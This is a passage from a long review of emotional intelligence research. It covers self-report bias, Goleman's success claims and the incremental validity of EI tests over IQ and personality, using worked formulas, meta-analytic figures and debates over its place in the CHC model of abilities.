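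Honest people may also misjudge themselves. In studies by Furnham, Delroy Paulhus and others, people's estimates of their own intelligence correlated at only about 0.30 with their test scores. Emotional skill may be especially hard to judge in oneself, because people get far less feedback on reading faces than on schoolwork, and a person who misses signs of irritation in others also misses the evidence of that mistake. In the MSCEIT 2 study, self-ratings were almost unrelated to scores.

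Trait theorists can accept all of this. If the trait consists of how people see themselves, a score based on a mistaken self-image still measures it correctly, and confidence in handling emotions may affect how people usually behave whether or not it is deserved. But the defence fails if people read the score as a measure of skill, which the word "intelligence" encourages them to do.

### The 2026 synthesis

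In January 2026, Petrides, van der Linden and colleagues returned to the question in *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*. They compiled correlations from published meta-analyses into a complete table for 12 characteristics, including the Big Five, cognitive ability, creativity, narcissism and both kinds of emotional intelligence.

The first analysis suggested three factors. Trait emotional intelligence loaded 0.80 on a factor with extraversion, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, while ability emotional intelligence loaded 0.01 on it. This is a very clear example of the jingle problem, though the more restrictive models built on the three factors failed.

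They then tried a model with one general factor behind all 12 characteristics. It fitted very badly, scoring 0.469 on an index where they required 0.90. They got a good fit (0.97) by allowing 33 of the 66 possible pairs of characteristics to correlate for reasons outside the factor. With so many exceptions, the good fit is weak evidence, much like Guilford's. In the final version, trait emotional intelligence loaded 0.96 on the general factor, ability emotional intelligence 0.19 and cognitive ability −0.04.

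The researchers describe trait emotional intelligence as the closest available marker of what the 12 characteristics share. They acknowledge that most of the 12 were self-report personality measures, which would pull any general factor towards a broad self-report questionnaire. The result is not new confirmation of the 2017 findings, because the new table's correlations between trait emotional intelligence and the Big Five are the same as the 2017 figures for the TEIQue.

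## What emotional intelligence predicts beyond IQ, from 1995

Most employers and schools care less about how psychologists classify emotional intelligence than about whether a test of it predicts anything that an IQ test doesn't. Daniel Goleman, a psychologist and science journalist, gave the best-known answer in his 1995 book *Emotional Intelligence*: "At best, IQ contributes about 20 percent to the factors that determine life success" (quoted by the book-summary site Heroic). He argued that when people with high IQs flounder and people with modest ones do surprisingly well, the difference often lies in self-control, persistence and the ability to motivate oneself.

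In ASCD's *On Emotional Intelligence* (1996), an interview for teachers, Goleman repeated the figure and said that it "leaves 80 percent to everything else". Asked whether research supported the link between emotional skills and success, he said that very impulsive second-grade boys were six to eight times more likely than other children to commit crimes and be violent in their teens. He also described the Stanford experiment in which preschool children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. Those who waited went on to score an average of 210 points higher on the SAT, the American college admission test.

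Neither finding compares emotional skill with IQ. SAT scores correlate strongly with IQ, and brighter children may also be better at waiting. Without IQ scores for the same children, nobody can say how much of the 210-point gap is due to self-control.

The claims soon grew. Penguin Random House advertises Goleman's next book, *Working with Emotional Intelligence*, by calling emotional intelligence "the single most important factor in job performance and advancement" and, for leaders, "almost 90 percent of what sets stars apart from the mediocre". In 2002 Goleman, Richard Boyatzis and Annie McKee reported that partners at a large accounting firm who were strong in self-regulation brought in 390 per cent more profit, or $1,465,000 a year, while strength in analytic reasoning added only 50 per cent.

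John Antonakis, a leadership specialist at the University of Lausanne, quotes this passage in his critical essay on the hype around emotional intelligence and finds its statistical meaning unclear. The choice of people is also a problem, because accountants rarely become partners without being good at analysis. The partners therefore probably differed little in analytical skill, so it couldn't explain much of the difference in their profits.

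Antonakis found similar claims from the publisher of the MSCEIT, which the researchers Mayer, Salovey and Caruso developed. The publisher attributed "one-quarter to nearly one-half of all job success" to emotional intelligence. Antonakis asked why the three researchers, who had publicly criticised Goleman's claims, let their publisher make such statements.

Lizhi FM's *The Overestimation of Emotional Intelligence*, an undated first-person article that appears to be by Goleman, calls it a myth that personal skills account for 80 per cent of business success. The writer blames a misreading of his books. He says that most researchers credit IQ with 10 to 20 per cent of career success, which leaves room for family background, social status and luck as well as emotional intelligence. On an Emory University blog, an admirer of Goleman's work makes this mistake, attributing the remaining 80 per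 cent to other characteristics, specifically abilities such as self-awareness.

### Why the other 80 per cent has no single owner

If IQ accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in success, the two correlate at about 0.45. The other 80 per cent includes personality, health, inherited money, luck, and errors in measuring success, which no ability can predict. Subtracting IQ's share therefore doesn't show how much of the rest is due to emotional intelligence or any other single trait.

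Goleman's reasoning about IQ would also work against emotional intelligence. If a test of emotional intelligence correlates at 0.3 with success, it accounts for 9 per cent of the variance, which by his reasoning leaves 91 per cent to everything else, including IQ. To find out what emotional intelligence contributes beyond IQ, researchers have to measure both, along with success, in the same people. They can't add the 9 per cent to the 20 per cent Goleman gave to IQ, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the two shares overlap.

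With two predictors, the calculation is short:

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Here *r*₁ is the correlation of IQ with the outcome, *r*₂ is the correlation of emotional intelligence with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests. *R*² is the share of variance in the outcome that the best weighted combination of the tests accounts for. The incremental validity of the emotional intelligence test is *R*² minus *r*₁², the share that IQ accounts for alone.

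Suppose IQ correlates at 0.5 with an outcome and emotional intelligence at 0.3. IQ alone then accounts for 25 per cent of the variance. If the two tests correlate at 0.3, the formula gives (0.25 + 0.09 − 0.09) / 0.91, or about 27.5 per cent, so the emotional test adds 2.5 points. The table shows how the gain depends on the overlap:

| Correlation between the two tests | Variance both explain together | Added by emotional intelligence |
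|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0% | 9.0 points |
| 0.15 | 30.2% | 5.2 points |
| 0.30 | 27.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.45 | 25.7% | 0.7 points |
| 0.60 | 25.0% | 0 |

The gain disappears at 0.6 because 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3, the correlation the emotional test would have with the outcome if IQ were the only link between them. A test can therefore predict job performance fairly well and still not improve the predictions of an employer who already has IQ scores.

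Measurement error can make emotional intelligence seem to improve prediction when it doesn't. Suppose the true correlations are those in the last row, but the researchers use a short IQ test with a reliability of 0.70. The IQ test then correlates less with both the outcome and the emotional test, and the formula gives emotional intelligence an increment of about 1.1 points. This happens because the emotional test measures some of the general intelligence that the IQ test missed. It is one reason Antonakis insists that studies correct for measurement error as well as control for IQ and personality, which most had not done.

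### Job performance

Van Rooy and Viswesvaran (2004) pooled 69 studies in a meta-analysis, *Emotional intelligence*. Emotional intelligence correlated at 0.23 with performance of various kinds (59 samples, 9,522 people) and at 0.22 with general mental ability (19 samples, 4,158 people). Its strongest correlation with a Big Five personality trait was 0.34, with extraversion. Van Rooy and Viswesvaran concluded that emotional intelligence did not improve predictions of performance based on general mental ability, but that general mental ability did improve predictions based on emotional intelligence. They called the claim that emotional intelligence could be the more important of the two "more rhetoric than fact".

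Their main figure pooled different kinds of measure. Joseph and Newman's 2010 meta-analysis separated scored ability tests from mixed questionnaires. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2011) did too, and added a category for questionnaires based on the ability theory. Both studies controlled for IQ and the Big Five.

Ability tests of emotional intelligence added very little to predictions of job performance. In *Some Research Findings and Remaining Questions* (2015), Joseph and Newman reported that these tests raised the explained variance by 0.2 percentage points in their own analysis and 0.4 in O'Boyle's. Mixed questionnaires added far more, but the 2015 reanalysis by Joseph and colleagues traced that gain to the known traits and self-ratings in them.

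O'Boyle's group got a low figure for ability tests because IQ and personality measures also predicted nearly all of what the tests predicted about job performance. Before any corrections, emotional intelligence correlated at 0.24 with job performance in 43 samples totaling 5,795 people, and the ability tests alone correlated at 0.21. Removing three studies in which people had rated their own performance made no difference.

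The relationship also depends on how much emotional labour a job involves, meaning how much people have to display or control feelings as part of their work, as nurses and sales staff do. Joseph and Newman found that people with higher scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence performed better in jobs with a lot of emotional labour but worse in jobs with little of it. Averaging across both kinds of job makes the relationship look weaker than it is in either.

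Joseph and Newman's model could explain the positive result. In it, people must first perceive an emotion, then understand it, and then regulate it, and regulation is the step that affects performance. Regulation would matter most to someone who deals with upset customers all day. The negative result is harder to explain. Antonakis has suggested that sensitivity to feelings can be a handicap, which he calls the "curse of emotion". A manager who is acutely aware of how much a decision will hurt people may put it off or make a worse one. This fits the finding, but it is a hypothesis about leaders' decisions, and Joseph and Newman's data cover many kinds of work.

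Even in emotionally demanding jobs, ability tests of emotional intelligence added only 1.5 percentage points of explained variance beyond IQ and personality. That is several times the average gain but corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. It might be worth having for a company that hires thousands of call-centre workers, if the test is cheap and predicts as well for applicants as it did for the people in the studies.

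A much larger meta-analysis, *Emotional intelligence and job performance* (Grobelny and colleagues, 2021), reports in its abstract a much higher overall correlation of 0.45, from 99 samples totalling 17,889 people. That alone doesn't contradict the low increments, because the correlation includes whatever emotional intelligence shares with IQ and personality. Self-reports had the strongest relationship with performance and scored ability tests the weakest, which also suggests caution. If emotional skill were what mattered, we should expect the tests that measure it directly to predict performance better than people's opinions of themselves.

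The MSCEIT's developers see the evidence more favourably. In 2025 Mayer and colleagues wrote that emotional intelligence improves the prediction of academic achievement, job performance, social relations and psychological health over other broad intelligences, such as verbal or spatial ability. This is a weaker test than the one in the two meta-analyses, because it doesn't control for personality. Emotional intelligence is still an unimpressive predictor of job performance, because it loses almost all its predictive value once an employer also has a personality inventory.

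### Grades

Emotional ability tests predict performance somewhat better in school than at work. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional intelligence predicts academic performance*, combined results for 42,529 students from 158 publications and found an overall correlation of 0.20 between emotional intelligence and academic performance. The correlation was 0.24 for ability tests, 0.19 for mixed questionnaires and 0.12 for other self-ratings, the reverse of the order for job performance.

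They then controlled for intelligence and the Big Five:

| Measure | Variance in academic performance added |
|---|---|
| Ability tests as a whole | 1.7 points |
| Understanding emotions (one branch) | 3.9 points |
| Managing emotions (one branch) | 3.6 points |
| Mixed questionnaires | 2.3 points |
| Other self-ratings | 0.7 points |

These gains are small but much larger than the 0.2 and 0.4 points for job performance. MacCann's group suggested that emotional skills help students cope with anxiety and boredom and get on with teachers and classmates, and that some subjects teach the same material that the tests cover. For example, explaining why a character in a novel feels betrayed is similar to answering a test question on understanding emotions. In keeping with this, ability scores predicted performance in the humanities better than in the sciences.

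The understanding branch gained the most, as we would expect if emotional knowledge helps with schoolwork. But it is also closest to verbal reasoning, so it would benefit most from any weakness in the intelligence tests used as controls. In the invented example, an IQ test with a reliability of 0.70 produced a spurious gain of 1.1 points. Such a weakness could explain part of a 3.9-point gain, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

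### Critics and defenders

Edwin Locke, a specialist in work motivation, raised the philosophical objection in 2005. He argued that emotional intelligence was not a form of intelligence and was defined so broadly that the term had no clear meaning. He also thought that companies should judge leaders by long-term profit. "Organizations, other than psychotherapy clinics, are not in the 'feel-good' business," he wrote. Landy also criticized the concept that year, but he suggested that ability tests might predict job satisfaction, the size of a person's social network, or who emerges as a leader better than they predict job performance.

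In 2009 Antonakis debated the subject with Neal Ashkanasy and Marie Dasborough in letters published in *The Leadership Quarterly*. He called incremental validity "the litmus test of validity" and warned that the concept of emotional intelligence might die out. About a decade later the journal published a second exchange, *Does Leadership Still Not Need Emotional Intelligence?*, by Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues. Those two and Ronald Humphrey conceded that much of the evidence available in 2009 had probably been "flimsy", but thought new studies had since strengthened it.

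The defenders' most effective argument was that critics held emotional intelligence to a higher standard than IQ. The uncorrected correlation with job performance was 0.24 for emotional intelligence, 0.23 for crystallized intelligence (from 18,619 people) and 0.14 for fluid intelligence (from 3,273 people). Evidence on leaders was thin for IQ too. The best-known meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17 between leaders' scores on written IQ tests and leadership, and the defenders knew of no meta-analysis that had linked leaders' IQs to their subordinates' performance. One meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.41 between leaders' emotional intelligence and their subordinates' performance.

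The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't address incremental validity. Two predictors can have equal correlations with an outcome because they measure much the same thing. The 0.24 correlation for emotional intelligence questionnaires may also come from their overlap with personality.

Peter Harms, Marcus Credé and Dustin Wood took the critics' side in the new exchange. Their strongest evidence was a 2010 meta-analysis of 62 samples, in which Harms and Credé had found that emotional intelligence and leadership correlated at 0.59 when the same people reported both, but at 0.12 when the two scores came from different sources. For transformational leadership, the kind that inspires followers, the correlation was 0.60 when people rated themselves on both, and 0.05 when they took the MSCEIT and others rated their leadership. People who think well of themselves tend to rate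 themselves highly on both emotional intelligence and leadership, which raises the correlation between self-reports.

The defenders also replied to Locke that profit depends not just on how well people do their assigned tasks but on whether they help colleagues without being told to, which psychologists call organizational citizenship, and on whether they steal, quarrel or waste time. Humphrey and two colleagues had found in 2017 that adding emotional intelligence to other predictors raised the explained variance from 15 per cent to 33 per cent with self-reports and to 62 per cent with mixed questionnaires.

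A figure of 62 per cent is suspiciously high for any psychological measure. Harms, Credé and Wood gave a likely reason. Bar-On's questionnaire, one of the mixed measures, includes the statement "I fight with people". Someone who agrees with it will also tend to quarrel at work, but the questionnaire is then measuring the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Even the more careful Wong and Law scale includes items on whether people set themselves goals and motivate themselves, which has little to do with emotions. Harms and his colleagues had trouble checking other tests for such items because publishers keep many of the questions secret.

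Price is another obstacle to independent checks. Antonakis calculated that a study of the MSCEIT with 200 people would cost a researcher $1,252.50 in test fees. Joseph and Newman, who are much more sympathetic to ability tests, made the same complaint and asked publishers to offer free or nearly free versions for research.

### How pooled results can mislead

Harms, Credé and Wood had two technical objections to the meta-analyses. One was that averaging correlations across different questionnaires can make emotional intelligence look more distinct from personality than it is. They imagined a scale A that correlates at 0.70 with emotional stability and 0.20 with agreeableness, and a scale B with these figures reversed. Both scales correlate at 0.30 with conscientiousness, and the three traits correlate at 0.30 with one another. Personality accounts for half the variance in each scale. But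 averaging the correlations gives 0.45 for both stability and agreeableness, and personality then appears to account for only 32 per cent. The estimate of how much emotional intelligence adds to prediction may therefore be too large.

The critics also object to relative weights analysis, which the defenders had relied on. This method takes the variance that a set of predictors explains together and divides it among them, including the part that several predictors share. A predictor's weight therefore doesn't measure how much explained variance would be lost without it. To demonstrate this, the critics took four invented traits that each correlated at 0.2 with an outcome and at 0.3 with one another. Together the traits explained 8.4 per cent of the variance. They then added a fifth predictor that was the sum of the first four. It could not contribute anything new, yet it got the largest weight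 of the five, 22.5 per cent of the explained variance.

The same thing had happened with real data. In a 2016 meta-analysis of leaders' emotional intelligence and their subordinates' job satisfaction, Humphrey and his colleagues attributed 25.3 per cent of the explained variance to self-reported emotional intelligence. According to the critics, adding it increased the variance explained by only 2.1 percentage points. For ability tests, the corresponding figures were 3.5 per cent and 0.2 points.

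The critics also doubted the quality of the studies in these analyses. They said O'Boyle's group had included a very large number of student studies that didn't measure job performance. Many other studies were too small. The correlation between MSCEIT scores and independent ratings of transformational leadership was 0.05, and reliably detecting one that small takes about 3,137 people. None of the studies that the defenders had praised for appearing in top journals came near that number. Small studies of small effects tend to reach statistical significance only when they happen to overestimate the effect, and journals prefer to publish significant results.

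The critics acknowledged that the 2015 reanalysis found an effect for ability tests, which the defenders emphasised. With the other predictors held constant, ability scores had a standardised weight of 0.19, close to the 0.21 for extraversion and above the 0.11 for emotional stability. That weight limits the gain in explained variance to about 3.6 points, and overlap among the predictors makes it smaller. The gain could still be much larger than the 0.2 points found in 2010. The two analyses, which share authors, therefore give different results for ability tests, and neither is enough to settle whether the tests improve prediction a little or hardly at all.

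### Lower estimates for IQ

All these increments depend on how well IQ predicts job performance. Antonakis thought that meta-analysts had overestimated what emotional intelligence adds because they assumed too low a correlation between IQ and performance. Joseph and Newman used 0.47, while he preferred about 0.70. He said that at this level, 85 per cent of people with above-median intelligence would have above-median job performance, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. This exaggerates the difference, because a correlation of 0.70 gives about 75 and 25 per cent if both scores follow a normal distribution.

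The high estimates for IQ rested on a correction for range restriction. People who had to pass a test to be hired differ less in their scores than all applicants do, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. The same was true of Guilford's military samples. Analysts raise the correlation to estimate what it would be among all applicants. If it is 0.30 among employees, and applicants' scores were one and a half times as spread out, the corrected figure is about 0.43.

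But many studies test current employees who were hired without that test. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so there is little to correct. Analysts had often applied the same large correction to these studies anyway, because they rarely knew how much restriction there was in each one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that this had inflated the results for many hiring methods. Their new estimate for IQ tests was 0.31, down from the 0.51 that had been standard since 1998. IQ would then account for about 10 per cent of the variance in job performance instead of 26 per cent.

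The revision makes room for emotional intelligence, but less than the size of the change suggests. Van Rooy and Viswesvaran's correlations, 0.23 with performance and 0.22 with IQ, give these results in the two-predictor formula:

| Assumed correlation of IQ with job performance | Explained by IQ alone | Added by emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (Antonakis's preferred figure) | 49.0% | 0.6 points |
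| 0.51 (standard figure from 1998) | 26.0% | 1.5 points |
| 0.31 (Sackett's estimate) | 9.6% | 2.8 points |

The gain nearly doubles between the second row and the third, but IQ and emotional intelligence together still explain only about 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent can't be credited to emotional intelligence, just as Goleman's 80 per cent couldn't. The table also doesn't control for personality, and doing so removed most of the gain for ability tests in the earlier meta-analyses. The figure for emotional intelligence stays at 0.23, and if it also includes too large a correction for range restriction, the last gain is too high.

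O'Boyle's group had assumed a correlation of 0.56 for IQ to make the test of emotional intelligence severe. By Sackett's figures the test was too severe, so the group's increment of 0.4 points for ability tests is probably somewhat low. Estimating how low would require a new analysis with the lower IQ figure and the same personality controls.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, went on to discuss how employers should choose and combine their methods. SIOP, the American society of industrial psychologists, suggests in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* that the strongest predictor may be the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score them by fixed rules. This result is relevant to the study of social skill because a candidate in an interview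 has to deal with another person. But interviewers also ask about experience and knowledge of the job, and a good score may reflect those instead.

Other specialists in hiring have disputed the revision. They say that Sackett's group dropped the correction for most studies instead of improving it, and that this decision was too subjective to justify demoting IQ tests. If they are right, the correlation between IQ and job performance is closer to 0.51, and emotional intelligence adds about 1.5 points before any control for personality.

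## Emotional ability among the broad abilities, from 2014

In 2014, some of the psychologists who had measured emotional intelligence's value to employers asked whether emotional skill belongs alongside memory and spatial skill in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, the standard classification of human abilities. It could belong there even if it added little to hiring decisions.

### What the hierarchy asks of a newcomer

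The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as the number of digits a person can hold in mind. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory, processing speed and visual-spatial skill. The top layer is *g*. Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025), in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, count nine broad abilities and over 100 narrow ones.

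The model merges the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with John Carroll's survey of the twentieth-century data, which obscures a disagreement about *g*. According to Stankov, Horn never accepted Carroll's reasons for putting *g* at the top. He and Cattell preferred to stop at a set of correlated broad abilities, and Horn and Carroll argued about it mostly in private.

To count as a broad ability, a proposed ability must include several narrow skills that form one factor, because a factor based on one test can't be distinguished from the quirks of that test. It must also correlate with the established broad abilities, but not so highly that it can't be separated from one of them.

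Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, provide a benchmark for "not so highly". They pooled 60 articles and found that broad abilities correlate with one another at an average of 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the method of estimation. If *g* alone accounts for these correlations and all the abilities load on it equally, each loading is the square root of the correlation, between 0.72 and 0.81. Mayer helped develop the MSCEIT, so he has a stake in which abilities count as broad intelligences.

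### Hierarchical and bifactor models

Analysts have two main ways of drawing *g* above a group of tests. Here is an invented test of reading faces in both:

```
Hierarchical model            Bifactor model

        g                     g       emotional factor
        | 0.8                  \         /
emotional ability          0.56 \       / 0.42
        | 0.7                    \     /
    faces test                 faces test
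```

In the hierarchical model, *g* affects the faces test only through emotional ability, so the test's loading on *g* is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In the bifactor model, each test loads directly on *g* and separately on a group factor, which contains only what the tests in that group share apart from *g*. The part of emotional ability that *g* doesn't explain has a loading of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the faces test's loading on the group factor is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

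The hierarchical and bifactor models are equivalent for a single test but differ when there are several. Suppose a test with written stories loads 0.5 on emotional ability. The hierarchical model then gives it loadings of 0.40 on *g* and 0.30 on the emotional factor, the same 4 to 3 ratio as the faces test. The bifactor model allows any ratio, so the story test could load 0.60 on *g* and only 0.10 on the emotional factor, as we would expect if it were mostly a reading test.

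Simonet and colleagues cite a comparison across many test batteries in which the bifactor model fitted better than the hierarchical one 90 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence for the bifactor model than it sounds, because a model whose loadings can vary more freely will usually fit better.

### The 2014 analysis

Carolyn MacCann, Dana Joseph, Daniel Newman and Richard Roberts applied these models to the MSCEIT in *Emotional intelligence is a second-stratum factor of intelligence* (2014). Roberts had criticized the test in 2001. They analyzed the scores of 688 students on 21 measures. Fifteen measured five established broad abilities, with three tests each for fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and the retrieval of ideas from memory. The other six were MSCEIT tasks, two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions.

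A model with a single factor for everything did not fit. Three others did about equally well. In the table, a higher fit index is better and a lower error is better:

| Model | Fit index (CFI) | Error (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, with one emotional ability under *g* | 0.977 | 0.062 |
| Eight correlated factors, three of them emotional | 0.976 | 0.064 |
| Bifactor | 0.973 | 0.072 |

The hierarchical model fit slightly better, and emotional ability loaded 0.80 on *g* in that model. This loading is near the top of the range implied by Bryan and Mayer's averages, so emotional ability is about as closely related to *g* as a typical broad ability is. MacCann's group proposed adding it to the CHC model as a broad ability like fluid reasoning or visual processing.

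The differences in the table are too small to favour the hierarchical model over the model with eight correlated factors. If the eight-factor model is right, perceiving, understanding and managing emotions are three related abilities, and there may be no single emotional ability to add to the broad abilities. The emotional factor's loading of 0.80 on *g* means that *g* accounts for 64 per cent of its variance, so the case for a separate emotional ability rests on the other 36 per cent.

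The earlier analysis used one sample and one emotional test, the MSCEIT, and with a single test it is hard to tell the effects of the test from those of the ability. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren repeated the analysis with other emotional tests and 830 people in *Emotional Intelligence as a Second Stratum Factor*, and their results again supported the hierarchical structure. Their study is the best single piece of support for MacCann's proposal.

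### The same answers, scored again

The MSCEIT's rating scales caused trouble here too. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2014), in *Profile Similarity Metrics as an Alternate Framework to Score Rating-Based Tests*, took MacCann's data and scored the answers differently. An invented item shows why. Two people rate how strongly a face shows each of four emotions, from 1 to 5:

| | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Surprise |
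|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| First person | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first person's ratings are all one point above the key, so they match its pattern exactly but never its values. The second person gives the keyed answer twice but mixes up sadness and surprise. A score based on distance from the key favours the second person. Legree and colleagues instead correlated each person's ratings with the key, which gives the first person 1.00 and the second 0.80. This removes the effects of two habits unrelated to reading emotions: rating everything high or low (Cronbach's "elevation"), and using more or less of the scale.

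With these habits removed, one factor best described the MSCEIT, and it loaded 0.79 on *g*, whereas the test's own theory predicts several factors with low loadings. The rescoring therefore agrees almost exactly with MacCann's analysis on how strongly emotional ability loads on *g*, but it does not support separate branches.

But Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, point out that this method doesn't show that each task measures a single ability, because ratings can be correlated with a key however many abilities they measure. They analysed the raw ratings of 2,303 people and found in each task, as they had predicted, one component for emotional ability and another for a general tendency to agree. Earlier research had linked that tendency to agreeableness, so it may partly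 explain why consensus scores on the MSCEIT correlate with agreeableness.

### The Geneva test and acquired knowledge

Simonet and colleagues ran a similar set of models on the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, which doesn't use consensus scoring. They used fluid reasoning as a proxy for *g*. A model with correlated factors and a bifactor model both fitted very well. They then examined whether the score on one part of the test adds any information beyond the general factor, which good fit doesn't show.

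Suppose someone adds up six tests like the invented faces test, each loading 0.56 on *g* and 0.42 on the emotional factor. The total has a high reliability, about 0.85, but about 55 per cent of its variance comes from *g* and only about 31 per cent from emotional skill as such. A publisher could truthfully report the 0.85, and a reader would take it as evidence that the total measures emotional skill precisely.

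On the Geneva test, only emotion regulation, the handling of one's own feelings, had enough reliable variance beyond the general factor to justify its own score. Recognising emotions, understanding them and managing them in other people did not. What remained of the emotional abilities after removing *g* still predicted some outcomes. Recognition and regulation improved the prediction of students' grades and of their emotional engagement with their studies, though in opposite directions, even with fluid reasoning and the Big Five held constant.

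Emotion regulation is the part of the test that separates most clearly from *g*, but it is also the part least like an intelligence test. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, explains that people taking this part choose the reaction they would most likely have, and score well if they consistently choose helpful strategies such as seeing a problem in a new light. That is typical performance, and Freudenthaler and Neubauer had shown that questions about what people usually do tend to measure personality. The wording can't fully explain the separation from *g*, though, because the questions on managing other people's emotions use it too, and scores on those did correlate with cognitive tests.

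Völker gave the Geneva test to 188 students at the University of Trier, along with three tests of fluid reasoning and three of acquired knowledge. Scores for recognising, understanding and managing emotions correlated mainly with the knowledge tests, which covered general knowledge, word meanings and finding nouns in jumbled letters. Scores for emotion regulation correlated least with the other scores, and slightly negatively with the jumbled-letters test.

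She suggests that people acquire emotional skill largely through experience, much as they acquire vocabulary. Carroll had come to a similar view of Guilford's behavioral tests when he classed what was left of them with knowledge. Her suggestion also fits the evidence she cites that training can improve emotional intelligence. Her sample was small, most of the students were women and most were in their first year, and university admission had already narrowed the range of ability, so the exact size of the correlations shouldn't carry much weight.

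In the analyses so far, models with a separate emotional factor fit better than models without one. This counts against classifying emotional ability under the CHC model's existing broad ability for acquired knowledge, which would leave the model unchanged and might make sense if emotional ability is mostly knowledge. But the analyses can only show that knowledge of emotions differs from the kinds of knowledge in the other tests, which might also be true of knowledge of cooking.

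### A correlation of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.19

Mayer and colleagues say that emotional intelligence correlates at about 0.60 with other broad abilities, after adjustment for unreliability. That agrees with MacCann's result, since a factor that loads 0.80 on *g* should correlate at 0.60 with one that loads 0.75.

Schlegel, Palese and colleagues (2020) found a far lower figure, an average correlation of 0.19, in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence*. They combined 471 results from 133 samples in which people had taken both an intelligence test and a test of recognising emotions from faces, voices or posture. The correlation hardly differed between fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, spatial skill, memory and speed, but measures of academic achievement such as SAT scores had no relation to emotion recognition.

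The two figures can both be right because 0.60 is the correlation between two factors, each built from what several tests share, while 0.19 is the correlation between two single tests, each with its own errors and peculiarities. If a faces test loads 0.5 on emotional ability, a reasoning test loads 0.7 on fluid reasoning, and the two abilities correlate at 0.60, the tests should correlate at 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is close to what Schlegel's group found.

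Random error explains only part of the drop. Walker and colleagues note that the emotion recognition tests in this literature have an average reliability of about 0.62. If the intelligence tests had a reliability of 0.85 (an assumption, because few studies report it), Spearman's correction would raise 0.19 to only about 0.26. The other reason for a low loading, that recognising emotions is a fairly marginal part of emotional ability, must explain the rest. The MSCEIT 2 results also suggested this, because perceiving emotions stood apart from the other three branches.

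Schlegel's group found that emotion recognition correlated somewhat more strongly with intelligence when tests were reliable, covered more emotions, or showed face, voice and body together. Some of the ability that intelligence doesn't explain seems to be perceptual. *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* (Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer, 2017), a study of 214 people, found that fluid reasoning and sensory sensitivity each explained a part of emotion recognition that the other didn't.

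Walker and colleagues suggest a different classification for the skill. They gave 253 adults from the general public four cognitive tests and four tests with faces (spotting a face in a degraded image, telling faces apart, remembering them, and naming their expressions). The face tests formed a separate factor, which loaded 0.48 on *g*. The researchers propose face processing as a candidate for the CHC model. On their view, naming an expression belongs with remembering a face, but not necessarily with knowing how to calm an upset friend.

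In *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences* (2021), Bryan and Mayer analyzed 87 studies and 2,322 correlations. Their results support dividing the broad abilities into those for reasoning about people, which include social and emotional intelligence, and those for reasoning about things, such as shapes and quantities. Social intelligence was closer to the abilities for reasoning about things than emotional intelligence was.

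### Objections to admission

In 2017 Stankov judged emotional intelligence "almost there but more work needed", mainly because of consensus scoring. Besides the link with agreeableness, he objected that the background of the people who supply the answer key is unknown, so comparisons between cultures may be meaningless. He also wanted the factor to appear with other emotional tests, and Evans and colleagues partly met this condition.

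Marina Fiori and John Antonakis reported a contrary result for the MSCEIT in *The ability model of emotional intelligence: Searching for valid measures*. They found the four branches but no overall emotional factor above them. They also extracted a general score, which personality, general intelligence and demographic characteristics together predicted with a multiple correlation of 0.76, leaving about 42 per cent of its variance unexplained. MacCann's model predicts a strong link with general intelligence, but the link with personality is harder to explain.

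Another objection applies to the broad abilities in general. Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, reanalysed some of the data sets behind Carroll's hierarchy with newer methods. They concluded that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad abilities from most of them, and that almost all of those abilities provided little or no information beyond *g*. They advised psychologists who assess individuals to concentrate on general intelligence. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom made similar criticisms of the model in 2019.

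If Benson's group is right, counting emotional ability among the broad abilities means less than it seems. Emotional ability could have the same standing as visual processing and still be of little use, because visual processing scores are of little use too. This doesn't make the abilities unreal, since Benson's group was judging what a score adds for someone interpreting it. A factor can exist in the correlations across thousands of people and still contribute too little to one person's result to be worth reporting. Simonet's findings for three of the four Geneva scores are an example of this.

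No official body decides what the CHC model contains. Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew's 2018 restatement of the model lists emotional intelligence as a tentative broad ability, alongside the senses of smell and touch, for which the evidence is also incomplete. Mayer and colleagues treat emotional intelligence as an established part of the model.

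## What a person adds to a group

People take every test in that dispute individually, but other research looks at what people achieve together. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied Spearman's method to 699 people in groups of two to five to find out whether a group that does well on one task also does well on others.

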